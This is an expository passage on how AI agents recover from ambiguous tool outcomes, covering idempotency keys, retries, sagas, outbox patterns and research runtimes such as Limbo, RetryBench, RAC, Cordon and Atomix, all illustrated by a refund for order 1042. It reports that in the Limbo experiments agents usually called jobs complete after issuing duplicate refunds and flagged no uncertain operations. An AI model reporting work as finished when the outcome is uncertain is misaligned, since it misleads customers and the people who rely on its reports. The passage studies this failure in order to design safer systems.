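Li studied late commits using Limbo, a benchmark with six simulated services and twelve types of job, such as billing several customers or announcing a software release. A program injects one of twelve kinds of fault and afterwards counts the effects in a ledger that the agent can't see. The agent can wait, or call a simulated human operator who looks up what happened and answers after 15 minutes. At the end, the agent reports a status and lists any operations it isn't sure about.

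Li calls two outcomes *observation-equivalent* if the reply is equally likely under both and every read before the effect becomes visible returns the same result. After a timeout, a refund that will never happen and a refund that will happen in 90 seconds are equivalent in this sense. Li proves that for a non-idempotent write without a key, no policy based only on such observations can be relied on to complete the job exactly once. For order 1042, the proof goes like this:

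1. Imagine two worlds. In one, the service never carries out the request. In the other, it does so after a delay δ.
2. Take any policy that is certain to get the refund made in the first world within some time *T*. The original request will never pay, so the policy must send another one before *T*.
3. Now choose a delay δ longer than *T* plus the ledger's lag λ. Until *T*, every read returns the same result in both worlds.
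4. A policy that acts only on what it observes therefore sends a second request in the second world too.
5. The original request then goes through, and the customer receives two refunds.

The proof leaves two options. If the service guarantees that it finishes or drops every request within a time Δ, the agent can wait Δ + λ after sending the request and then read the ledger. Otherwise, the policy can leave some cases to a person, without guaranteeing that the job will be completed.

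Li's other proof shows that resending the request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives produces exactly one refund, however late the original request is. The service pays at most once because the original and every resend carry the same key, and it pays at least once because the agent keeps resending until the service acknowledges a payment. The proof assumes that an acknowledgement eventually arrives and that the key hasn't expired by then.

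The timeline below shows a careful agent without a key, using a ledger that is always current.

| Time after the request | What the agent does | Refunds in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Requests the refund, which enters a queue | 0 |
| 30 s | Receives a timeout | 0 |
| 35 s | Reads the ledger and finds no refund | 0 |
| 40 s | Requests the refund again and receives a success reply | 1 |
| 50 s | Reads the ledger, finds one refund and tells the customer | 1 |
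| 90 s | Has already finished | 2 |

The agent checked before it retried and again before it reported, and both reads were accurate. In one of Li's recorded runs, Claude Opus 5.5 did the same after a timeout on a LinkedIn post. It looked for the post, published it again, looked once more and reported the job complete. The original post then appeared at 90 seconds. A state check that runs as soon as the agent finishes would also pass, so if requests can commit late, the shop has to run the check again later.

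### What the models did

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate for the six models Li classes as frontier, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried out the write, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried out the write but returned an error code | 8% |
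| The write committed 90 seconds late | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

These models nearly always read the state back after a timeout, which works if the effect is already visible. Two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, duplicated 18% of writes after a lost acknowledgement and 47% after a misleading error code. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success reply and has no reason to check. Only an idempotency key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate, which is why all six models had almost the same duplication rate for this fault.

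The models differed more when the write committed late. GPT-6 Astra created duplicates in 25% of episodes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%, though the 95% intervals are wide (13–42% and 51–82%). Agents that never resent the write almost never caused a duplicate. In one recorded run, Astra found no post after the timeout and did not publish it again.

In 123 late-commit episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before resending the write, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were reading from a source with a documented lag, and they measured the wait from when they received the error, which was too early. Suppose the ledger lags by two minutes and the agent gets a timeout at 30 seconds. The refund commits at 90 seconds, so it won't be visible until 210 seconds. The agent checks the ledger at 150 seconds, finds nothing and resends the refund.

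Letting an agent read back the record after a write can make duplicates more likely. Frontier models duplicated 13% of non-idempotent writes when they had no way to check them, 28% when they could check a current record, and 31% when the record lagged. They called the operator in 87% of episodes without a read-back, but usually trusted what they read when they had one.

In a statistical breakdown that Li added after the preregistered analysis, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when an immediate read-back could show whether the request had taken effect. For late commits and double deliveries, the model accounted for only 8%, while the service's contract, meaning whether it accepts idempotency keys and how it can be read, accounted for 81%. For these faults, then, the shop would gain more from a refund service that accepts keys than from a better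 model. The software around the model made very little difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal loop running the same models.

Every instruction in the main experiment ended by asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% where a read-back could show whether the action had happened, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Customers don't write "exactly once" when they ask for a refund, so the shop should put that requirement in the agent's standing instructions.

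In 90% of the 1,279 main-experiment episodes with a duplicate, the agent described the job as completed in its final report, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. In the timeline above, even an honest report would be wrong unless it mentioned that the original request might still go through.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key. Agents attached one in 98% of episodes with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Duplicates after late commits fell from 61% to 9%, and after double deliveries from 74% to 7%. In 432 late-commit cases where the agent retried with its original key, there were no duplicates.

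Li also tested a *guard*, a program of under two hundred lines that sits between the model and its tools. It attaches keys where the service accepts them and reads back the system's state before any identical retry. If it can't verify a write, it blocks the repeat and prompts the model to call a human. With keys on every write, the guard raised the share of jobs done exactly once to 99% across all faults in that test.

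On the original services, however, the guard made one good model, GPT-6 Sol, perform worse. The guard sent the model a message saying it would check before any identical retry. The model then called the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's check couldn't detect queued requests either, so the message was falsely reassuring. It would be better to tell the model only that the outcome is unknown.

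If the service accepts no keys, the only option left is to wait. When every late request committed after exactly 90 seconds, a policy of waiting two minutes before checking did the job exactly once in 99% of episodes, compared with 93% for keys with the guard. The next table shows the results when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Policy | Done exactly once | Average time per job |
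|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write, agent alone | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting an hour fails whenever the request takes longer than that, as it did in 18% of these cases. A comparison policy with perfect information about the queue waited only as long as necessary and reached 99%, at 19.5 minutes per job. A shop should ask its payment provider how long a request can stay in progress. Waiting is a good method if the provider guarantees a limit of two minutes, but no wait is safe if the provider can't give a limit.

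The percentages cover only episodes in which Li deliberately caused a fault, so they don't measure how often real refunds go out twice. The services are simulated, and Li chose the mix of delays, which strongly affects how well each waiting time does. The simulated operator always tells the truth, which makes calling a human look better than it would with a busy support desk. The experiments cover only twelve types of job, mostly short ones, and it was after registering the original plan that Li added the tests of waiting and of keys on every write. None of this affects the proofs, which depend only on their stated assumptions.

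### Keeping every possible state in view

If a read-back can't settle what happened, the agent has to act under uncertainty. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, propose keeping a list of every state that fits the evidence so far. Each new observation removes the states that don't fit it. A program permits an action only if it would cause no new violation, such as a second refund, in any state still on the list.

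After the timeout for order 1042, the program lists three possibilities: the request will never run, the refund exists, or the request is still in the queue. If an up-to-date ledger shows no refund, the program rules out the second. It still blocks another request, because that would cause a double refund if the original is in the queue. If the service guarantees that it finishes or drops every request within two minutes, and an up-to-date ledger shows no refund after that time, the original will never run, so the program permits a retry.

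The agent may likewise call the job done only if the goal holds in every state on the list and will still hold after any outstanding requests take effect. In the timeline above, this rule would have blocked the message to the customer at 50 seconds.

While the outcome of one step is unknown, the agent can carry on with other steps that don't depend on it. It can cancel the lamp while it waits to find out whether the refund went through. The confirmation email has to wait, because it will state that the shop has paid the money.

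Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the permitted actions on 37 small simulated cases. A planner that looked up to six steps ahead completed 28 of them with proof. Three simpler methods, two of them lists of fixed rules, also completed 28 each. The planner spent a total of 9.5 seconds choosing its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for the main set of rules. Fixed rules would be the sensible place for a shop to start.

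In another experiment, two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed the actions, and the same program blocked unsafe ones. The models completed 30 of 58 cases with proof when the prompt included the planner's recommended next step, and 9 when it included only the evidence. The recommendation also reduced false claims of completion from 218 to 76. This shows that small models benefit when another program works out the next step, but not that the program has to be a planner, since nobody tested advice from the simple rules.

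The method also relies on a complete list of possible delays and outcomes for each service, which its programs were given but shops rarely have. If the real outcome is missing from the list, the program may permit a retry that causes a duplicate. In one of the 37 cases, the effect had taken place but the service offered no query to confirm it, so no method could prove completion.

### Deciding whether to retry

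Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, reduce the decision to a short rule. Let *W* be the set of situations that fit the reply, the read-back and the service's documented guarantees. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if

for every *w* in *W*, the original request has ended in *w* and had no effect.

An empty read-back does not meet this condition, because *W* still includes a queued request and, if the read may be stale, a finished refund. If the evidence contradicts the guarantees, *W* is empty and the condition is technically met, so Liu and colleagues add a rule that a contradiction never counts as permission.

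The rule is for judging the agent's decision separately from its result. An agent that retries without protection after an empty read may, by luck, issue exactly one refund. A test that checked only the ledger would pass it, although the same decision would have paid the refund twice in other situations that looked identical.

A program should apply the rule, because a model's choice can depend on irrelevant wording. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a timeout, a full description of the service's guarantees, the valid original key and a second, useless key. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labelled the useless one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. In another test that offered no key, Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often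 when "retry" came first in the list of options. All the models ran without step-by-step reasoning on four simulated software tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in real work.

The rule may be too strict when a duplicate costs little. Let *q* be the probability that the original request has paid or will still pay, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *H* the cost of having a person investigate. Retrying is cheaper on average if *qD* < *H*. If a duplicate costs $40 and the staff time costs $5, *q* must be below 12.5%. Few shops know *q* for their refund service, and it can change suddenly when the service is overloaded, so the strict rule is safer for refunds. A second confirmation email does almost no harm, so the shop may reasonably resend it on weaker evidence.

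When the agent calls a human, its message should, following Zhu and colleagues, list the exact request, the effects known so far, the possibilities still open, the work remaining and the actions still permitted, not just "refund failed". For order 1042, it might read: "I requested a $40 refund at 14:02 and got no reply. The ledger showed no refund at 14:10, but the request may still go through. The lamp has been cancelled, but the email has not been sent. Do not issue another refund until the payment provider confirms that the first request can no longer go through."

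The table applies these rules to a refund. "Time limit" means the longest the service can take to finish or drop a request, plus the ledger's lag. The agent starts counting when it sends the latest request.

| Evidence | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent one request, and the ledger shows one matching new refund | Stop and report the refund | The postcondition holds, and no other request is outstanding |
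| The original request carried a key that the service honours and still keeps | Retry with the same key and the same request | The service will ignore any repeat |
| The key has expired, or the original request had none | Do not rely on a key; use the rows below | A new key doesn't protect against the original request |
| The service confirms that the original request ended without a refund | Retry | Nothing can arrive later |
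| The service returns "busy, try later" and documents that this means it did nothing | Wait as long as it asks, then retry | The service never started the refund |
| The ledger shows no refund, and the time limit has not passed | Wait, then read again | The refund may be late or not yet visible |
| The ledger shows no refund, and the time limit has passed | Retry | The original request can no longer pay |
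| The ledger shows no refund, and the service has no known time limit | Call a human | No length of waiting proves that the request is dead |
| The agent can't read the ledger | Call a human | The agent has no evidence either way |
| The ledger shows two refunds, or the evidence contradicts the service's guarantees | Stop and call a human | Another automatic attempt could add to the damage |

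## Workflows of several steps: committing, undoing and resuming

Order 1042 can still end up half done even when the shop can determine what happened to each call. The job has three steps, and a failure partway leaves a state that nobody asked for, such as a cancelled lamp with no refund. If each step failed independently 2% of the time, 5.9% of jobs would fail, about two thirds of them after at least one step had taken effect. Depending on the systems involved, a workflow can make the steps take effect together, undo the finished ones, or continue until all are done.

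### Transactions in one database

The database *transaction* that saved a refund together with its idempotency key can group any reads and writes in the same database. At the end, the program either *commits*, which makes every change permanent, or *aborts*, which discards them all. In 1983, Theo Härder and Andreas Reuter described what a transaction should provide in four properties whose initials spell ACID:

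- *Atomicity*: the database applies all of the changes or none of them.
- *Consistency*: a transaction that starts from a state obeying the database's rules ends in one that obeys them too.
- *Isolation*: transactions that run at the same time have the same result as if they had run one after another.
- *Durability*: committed changes survive a crash.

Suppose the shop keeps its orders and its payment ledger in the same database. One transaction can cancel the lamp and add the $40 refund. If the server loses power between the two writes, the database uses its log to undo the first when it restarts. A support employee who opens the order during the transaction sees either both changes or neither.

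Consistency covers only declared rules. A rule that refunds may not exceed charges would block a $400 refund, but not a refund for the clock instead of the lamp. A transaction makes the writes happen together, but the shop still needs the postcondition and the frame condition to tell whether they were the right writes.

The transaction still covers only the shop's own database, so an abort can't reverse a payment by the card processor or recall an email.

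### Two-phase commit

Engineers extended transactions to several systems with *two-phase commit*. A program called the coordinator runs it:

1. The coordinator asks every participant to *prepare*. Each one does its part provisionally, saves enough to disk to finish or discard it after a crash, locks the records concerned, and votes yes or no.
2. If all vote yes, the coordinator saves the decision to commit and sends it to everyone. If any participant votes no or doesn't answer, the coordinator decides to abort.

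A participant that has voted yes can no longer commit or abort on its own. If the coordinator crashes then, the participant has to keep its records locked until it receives the decision. The protocol works around the two generals problem by guaranteeing only that no participant commits while another aborts, not that they finish by any particular time.

For order 1042, the card processor would have to reserve the refund, lock the payment and wait for the shop's coordinator. If the coordinator crashed, the processor's records could stay frozen. Few companies would accept that risk from thousands of customers' programs. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives this blocking and the overhead of coordination as reasons for choosing a looser method. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't offer the prepare step anyway. A mail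 server, for example, can only accept or reject a message, with no step in between for holding it until the other systems are ready.

Some services let a client reserve something first, then confirm or cancel it. A hotel can hold a room and later confirm or release it, and a card payment can start with an authorisation that reserves the money. Engineers call this pattern *try-confirm-cancel*. It works well where it exists, but each tool needs three operations instead of one.

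Locks also cause longer delays with agents, because a model takes much longer to generate its next call than a database takes to write a row. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, a lock on the whole workflow blocked every other agent for the roughly 0.7 seconds that GPT-4o-mini took to respond. An agent that stopped to ask the customer a question could hold the lock for an hour.

### Sagas

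In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of smaller transactions T₁, …, Tₙ that each commit straight away. Every transaction except the last has a *compensation*, an operation that offsets its effect, so there are compensations C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁. A saga then runs in one of two ways:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if step *j* + 1 fails,

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

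The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The last transaction needs no compensation, since the saga is complete once it succeeds.

| Step | Operation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancel the lamp | Put the lamp back on the order |
| 2 | Refund $40 to the card | Charge the card $40 |
| 3 | Send the confirmation email | None |

Suppose the shop cancels the lamp and the processor then rejects the refund because the card account no longer exists. The saga puts the lamp back on the order and never sends the email. The records agree again, but the customer will receive a lamp they tried to cancel. Undoing every step makes sense for a trip when the flight is unavailable, but here it would be better to keep the cancellation and ask the customer where to send the money. The shop still has to decide, for each kind of failure, whether the saga should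 undo the earlier steps.

The processor must also have clearly rejected the refund. After a timeout, restoring the lamp could leave the customer with both the lamp and the $40, so the workflow has to find out whether the refund went through before it compensates.

A compensation can fail too. Another customer may have bought the last lamp, or the shop may need the original customer's permission to charge the card again. Sagas also give up isolation, so a stock report that runs between the cancellation and its compensation will count a lamp that is about to be removed from stock. Because of these weaknesses, the steps that are hardest to undo should come last. The cancellation comes before the refund because reinstating the order is easy while recharging a card is awkward, and the email comes last because it cannot be undone.

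The state check needs to accept two outcomes. In the first, the full postcondition holds. In the second, the lamp is active, the ledger has no new refund, the mail log has no confirmation, and the agent has told the customer that the job was not done. Any other combination means the job is half-finished and a person needs to handle it.

### The outbox pattern

The shop has to record the refund in its database and get an email to the customer. If it sends the email first and the database transaction then aborts, the customer has a confirmation of something that isn't on record. If it commits first and crashes before sending, the customer hears nothing. The *outbox pattern* solves this by turning the email into a database write:

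1. In one transaction, the workflow records that the processor has confirmed the refund and adds a row to a table called the outbox. The row holds the recipient, the text and an identifier.
2. A separate program, the relay, looks for unsent rows and passes each one to the mail provider.
3. Once the provider has accepted the email, the relay marks the row as sent.

If the transaction aborts, the row disappears with it. If the relay crashes, it finds the row again after restarting. But if the crash comes after the relay sends the email and before it marks the row as sent, the customer gets two copies unless the mail provider treats the row's identifier as an idempotency key.

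With this pattern, the agent's email tool only adds a row, and it should return "queued", not "sent". The tool should also reject the call if the workflow hasn't yet recorded the refund, so the agent can't confirm a refund by calling the tools in the wrong order.

### Resuming after a crash

Platforms such as Temporal, DBOS and Restate provide *durable execution*, which lets a workflow continue after the computer running it crashes. The developer writes the job as a program and marks its calls to outside systems as steps, and the platform logs each step's result. After a crash, the platform reruns the program from the beginning, but returns the saved result for any step already in the log. The program soon reaches the point where it stopped and resumes making real calls.

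For order 1042, the log might look like this when the server crashes:

| Step | Saved result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what to do next | Cancel the lamp |
| Cancel the lamp | Done |
| Ask the model what to do next | Refund $40 to the card |
| Refund $40 to the card | No entry yet |

The log includes the model's outputs because the model may generate something different from the same input. If the log held only the tool results, the model might choose $40 of store credit after the restart instead of the card refund. If the processor had paid just before the crash, the customer would get both, and an idempotency key wouldn't help because the store credit goes through a different service. Clock readings and random numbers need logging for the same reason. The rest of the program must follow the same steps each time it runs, or it won't match its log.

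The missing entry in the last row doesn't show whether the processor paid before the crash. The platform will run the step again, so both attempts need the same idempotency key.

Mohammadi and colleagues killed their own prototype at four points around a write to a local database, 50 times at each point. The prototype never made the write twice. But when they killed it before the write, the write was lost in every trial, even if the prototype had already logged it as pending. Durable execution is designed to finish steps interrupted in this way.

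Many agent frameworks instead save *checkpoints*, copies of the agent's conversation and working memory. Restoring a checkpoint takes the agent back to an earlier point but does not undo changes to the ledger or the customer's inbox. Unless something else prevents it, the agent will then repeat whatever it did after the checkpoint.

### Leaving the decision to a person or a model

None of these methods was designed for programs that choose their own steps, and researchers have proposed several adaptations for agents. The adaptations differ mainly in who or what decides whether to keep an effect.

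In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let a person decide whether to keep or undo an action after it has run. They argued that people can judge a result more easily than the code or calls that would produce it, which is plausible for a refund. To protect the person while the agent acts, their runtime offers an undo function where possible, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it. For actions with no undo, such as sending an email, it limits the damage by restricting the agent's permissions. Blocking an agent from sending email, however, prevents correct confirmations as well as wrong ones. The paper lists design ideas and a runtime among its contributions, but no experiment. A shop using this approach would also need staff to check every result before the undo period ends.

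Chang and Geng's SagaLLM commits each step as it runs, and a failure triggers the compensations. The system records which steps depend on which so that it can work out what to undo. Separate language-model agents with short contexts validate the plan and the results, because Chang and Geng believe that a model can't reliably check itself. They base this partly on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which is a poor argument because those theorems concern what formal systems can prove, not whether a model can notice its own mistakes. Experiments provide better support for separate validators. In RUIBench, for instance, a fresh copy of the same model recognised most of the failures that the acting agent had reported as successes.

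Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, redefine all four ACID properties for agents and test them on data analysis. Their agent explores the data, runs some code, and keeps the result only if it passes validation. Otherwise the system discards the attempt and tries again. Validation looks for execution errors, asks a language model to review the work, and measures how well the evidence supports the agent's decisions. For an output of *n* tokens (the pieces of text a model generates), it computes the confidence

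exp( (1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model assigns to the *i*-th token. The system computes this with and without the evidence in the context. If the evidence hardly changes the figure, the decision probably doesn't rest on it, and the agent has to try again.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, this raised the score from 64.0 for Claude Code to 74.6 when both used the same Qwen model, and from 74.2 to 77.4 with GLM-5.2. When Sun and colleagues left failed attempts in the agent's files and memory, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0 to 78.3. But discarding an analysis wastes only computing time, and they tested no payments or emails. Their confidence measure would be unreliable for checking a refund. If the refund service wrongly replies "refunded", that reply makes the sentence "the refund is complete" far more probable, so the decision would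 count as well supported even though the ledger shows no refund.

### Leaving the undoing to a program

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take recovery out of the agent's hands. A program between the agent and its tools logs every call. When a call fails, the program does the following:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
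3. If both fail, it runs the compensations for all the completed calls in reverse order.
4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context.

The program needs a record of which tool undoes which. A developer can specify that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight", or the tool's author can add this to its MCP description. If neither has done so, the program queries a language model, as it did by default in the experiments. If it still finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a command that prints text has no opposite and shouldn't cause an error. But an email tool has no opposite either, so the program would treat it as having no side effects even if the customer had already received a confirmation. Labelling read-only tools would remove the need to guess. Trying an alternative tool risks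 a double refund, as it does in ToolGate.

On tau2-bench's airline tasks, agents succeeded in 97% of runs with RAC and 82% without it. Declining a task counted as a success if the agent left nothing behind. In a more relevant test, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left a clean state in two of three runs, and the paper records 15 compensations for this task, where two would have been enough. With GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs, as did every other method tried. RAC is meant for this situation, and the results don't support the paper's claim that it ensures a consistent state.

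The evidence has other weaknesses. Perera and colleagues ran each problem three times, and for one planning problem, two of the paper's tables give different results for what seems to be the same test (three successes out of three, and one out of three). They excluded AppWorld because they considered it read-only, although its tasks include payments. They also found SagaLLM much slower and more expensive than RAC. In one run without limits, it reportedly carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations. But they had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would work, so some of its problems may come from the repair.

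### Holding effects back

RAC and SagaLLM let each effect happen and undo it later. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays effects until a program has checked the whole task. File changes go into a shadow copy visible only within the task, while messages and calls to outside services wait in the runtime's outbox. When the agent has finished, the program checks all the pending effects together, including which earlier results each one came from. If they pass, the runtime copies the files into place and releases the messages and calls; otherwise, it discards everything. A policy can also require a person to approve a particular action.

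Checking the whole task can catch problems that no single call reveals. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to its team. Each call is routine, but the record of where the data came from shows that the message derives from the logs containing the key.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. An ordinary agent committed the effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. A system that blocked everything would also stop all 45, so Cordon's effect on ordinary work matters too. Agents did about as well with Cordon as without it on subsets of τ-bench (90.0% with, 87.5% without) and Terminal-Bench (100% for both). The paper reports no test on safe workflows that closely resemble the harmful ones, where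 false alarms are most likely. All the runs that involved a model used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Delaying an effect also delays finding out whether it worked. In Cordon, the refund for order 1042 would wait in the outbox because it is a call to an outside service. Before releasing it, the program could check that the agent had requested only a $40 refund, but not that the card account still existed.

### How Atomix commits and aborts

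Atomix avoids some of this problem by treating effects differently according to whether anything can undo them.

| Class | When the tool runs | What happens on abort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | As soon as the agent calls it | Atomix runs the compensation | Cancelling the lamp |
| Bufferable | At commit | Atomix discards the call | Writing a local file |
| Irreversible | At commit | Atomix discards the call | Sending the confirmation |

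A refundable purchase counts as reversible with a cost, because cancelling it may incur a fee. An optional additional class covers services that accept idempotency keys.

A transaction in Atomix goes through four stages:

1. *Recording.* Each tool has an adapter, a small program that records what a call reads, what it changes and which class its effect belongs to. The cancellation runs at once. When the agent calls the email tool, the adapter holds the call and replies that the email is queued.
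2. *Sealing.* Once every call has returned, the program that runs the agent seals the transaction. After that, any attempt to add a read or an effect aborts it.
3. *Checking.* Atomix waits for earlier work on the same records to finish, then checks that what the agent read is still current. The shop can add a test of its own here.
4. *Commit or abort.* On commit, Atomix accepts the reversible effects as final and releases the held calls. On abort, it discards the held calls and runs the compensations in reverse order.

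The checking stage protects agents that work on the same order at the same time. Each transaction T has a number *e*(T), and later transactions have higher numbers. For every record *r*, Atomix keeps a counter called the *frontier*. The frontier reaches *e* only when every transaction on *r* with a number below *e* has finished. T may commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(T) for every record *r* that T has read or changed.

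Suppose one agent changes the delivery address of order 1042 in transaction 7 while another cancels the order's lamp in transaction 8. Transaction 8 has to wait for 7, and if 7 has changed the order since 8 read it, Atomix aborts 8 and reruns it on the new version. In a test with four agents working on the same orders, Atomix committed no conflicting changes in 100 runs, while locks around single calls let through about five per run. Those locks were released after an agent read an order and before it wrote to it.

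The shop must label the refund either irreversible or reversible. If it chooses irreversible, the refund waits for the commit along with the email. According to the published algorithm, Atomix then processes the effects in order, so it treats the lamp's cancellation as final before it requests the refund. If the processor rejects the refund, a person has to deal with a cancelled lamp and no money returned. If the shop chooses reversible, the refund runs when the agent calls it. Any rejection then comes before the commit, so Atomix can undo the lamp's cancellation and discard the email. Reversing a refund means recharging the card, which is awkward, but reversible is still the better label for this job because only the email is left to send once the refund has gone through.

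Atomix doesn't check whether the agent's actions make sense. In 22 trials with transactions that broke the task's rules, it committed them all. After Mohammadi and colleagues added a test at the checking stage, it committed none. The shop could test most of the postcondition and the frame condition at that stage, but it could test the condition on the email only after sending the email.

### How well Atomix recovers

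Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on τ-bench's retail tasks and made calls fail at random. Some calls failed before taking effect, some failed after taking effect, and some ran twice. A run counted as clean only if the task succeeded and left no duplicates or leftovers. Each figure comes from 30 tasks.

| Method | Clean success, 10% of calls faulty | Clean success, 30% of calls faulty |
|---|---|---|
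| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% |
| Saga | 37% | 7% |
| Locks, log and rollback | 33% | 3% |
| No transactions | 27% | 0% |

At the higher rate, Atomix succeeded on 17 tasks and checkpoint replay on 16, so the two are statistically tied. They also tied in a larger comparison with 114 runs each. Two other methods, not shown in the table, scored 3% and 7% at the higher rate.

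A 30% fault rate is a stress test, because a job of ten calls would avoid faults only 3% of the time, and a method that can't recover would nearly always fail. The alternatives to Atomix don't score as low on every kind of task. On a set of web-browsing tasks with the same fault rate, the method with locks, a log and rollback did much better than it had before, though its 48% was still below the 57% for Atomix.

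The results also conflict on which faults Atomix handles better. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to calls that take effect but return an error. On τ-bench, Atomix was ahead when they injected only this fault (63%, against 43% for sagas and 30% for no transactions), but not when they injected only duplicate calls (67%, against 70% and 73%). Their artificial test gave the opposite result. At a 30% fault rate, Atomix and sagas both recovered from 98% of the faults in which a call took effect but returned an error, and they differed only on duplicates (100% for Atomix, 17% for sagas). The paper doesn't reconcile these findings. The researchers also tested their own short versions of the methods, so a mature product might do better than the version that represents it here.

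The results for emails are clearer. After the agent had called the email tool, Mohammadi and colleagues aborted the workflow in five ways, 100 times each. The table shows how many emails went out that shouldn't have.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
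| Saga | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |

Every method also sent all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Try-confirm-cancel and the locking method did equally well once the researchers wrote code to handle the email tool. That took about 50 lines per tool for try-confirm-cancel and about 30 for locking, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. So what matters is holding the email back, which several designs can do.

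These results rest on strict assumptions. Every call that has an effect must go through an adapter, and a coding agent that can run its own scripts could easily send an email without one. The adapters must also be right. In tests of 200 trials each, adapters that listed too few records let through 66 conflicting changes, and adapters with the wrong class released 17 irreversible effects. Listing too many records caused no errors but reduced parallel work, so listing more is safer when a developer is unsure. The prototype runs in a single process on one computer. A shop with many servers would need a shared frontier and a shared log, which Mohammadi and colleagues have only sketched.

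Atomix can't make two irreversible effects happen together either. It releases them one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it stops and reports which effects it has already released. The same limit makes two-phase commit impractical here, and only the outside services could remove it.

### Choosing a design for order 1042

| Design | What makes an effect final | When an email goes out |
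|---|---|---|
| GoEX | A person accepts the result | When the agent calls the tool, if it has permission |
| SagaLLM | The step commits, and no later failure or validator undoes it | When its step runs |
| RAC | The call succeeds, and no later failure triggers a rollback | When the agent calls the tool |
| Agentic Transaction | Error checks and models' scores pass a threshold | Not tested |
| Cordon | A program approves the whole task, sometimes with a person | After approval |
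| Atomix | Earlier work has finished and the agent's reads are current | At commit |

The shop probably needs none of these for order 1042. Customers cancel items every day, so a developer can set the order of the steps in advance in an ordinary workflow: cancel the item, refund it with an idempotency key, and put the email in the outbox once the processor has confirmed the refund. A durable execution platform can resume the job after a crash, and the agent only has to work out which item the customer means. Atomix and Cordon are more useful when the agent chooses the steps itself, as in coding or planning a trip. Both are research prototypes that only their own developers have tested.

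Holding effects back can lead an agent to report success falsely. Suppose the agent requests a confirmation email, receives the reply "queued", and tells the customer that the confirmation is on its way. If the transaction then aborts, that message is false, even though every tool worked as designed. Atomix reports the outcome of each transaction to the agent, which should wait for that report before writing its closing message. Chen and colleagues treat the agent's final answer to the user as another effect, so it also stays in the outbox until the transaction commits.

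## Asking for approval before a change and reporting it afterwards

People can still stop a change before it happens, and afterwards they need to know whether it did. If the runtime holds effects back until commit, the shop can conveniently ask for approval before the commit. The shop still has to decide what to show the customer, what their "yes" covers, and what the agent may say once the job is over.

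### Showing the change first

A preview lists the effects of a request before any of them happen. For order 1042 it could read:

- Lamp: active, will become cancelled
- Refund: $40.00 to the card ending 4417
- Confirmation: one email to the address on file
- Clock: no change

The last line comes from the frame condition, and it lets a customer who meant the clock notice the mistake.

A program has to compute these lines from the order database, preferably with the same code that will make the change. A preview written by the model only describes what the model intends to do, and the later call may differ. Many tools offer a *dry run*, which performs the checks and calculations but saves nothing. Terraform's plan is one example. For changes within one database, a developer can build a dry run by starting the real transaction, listing the differences and then aborting. The developer needs to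 switch off any steps outside the database first, such as sending email, because aborting the transaction won't undo them.

A dry run cannot rule out that the card processor will reject the refund a minute later. The order may also change in the meantime, so the approved request should include the order's version tag from the preview.

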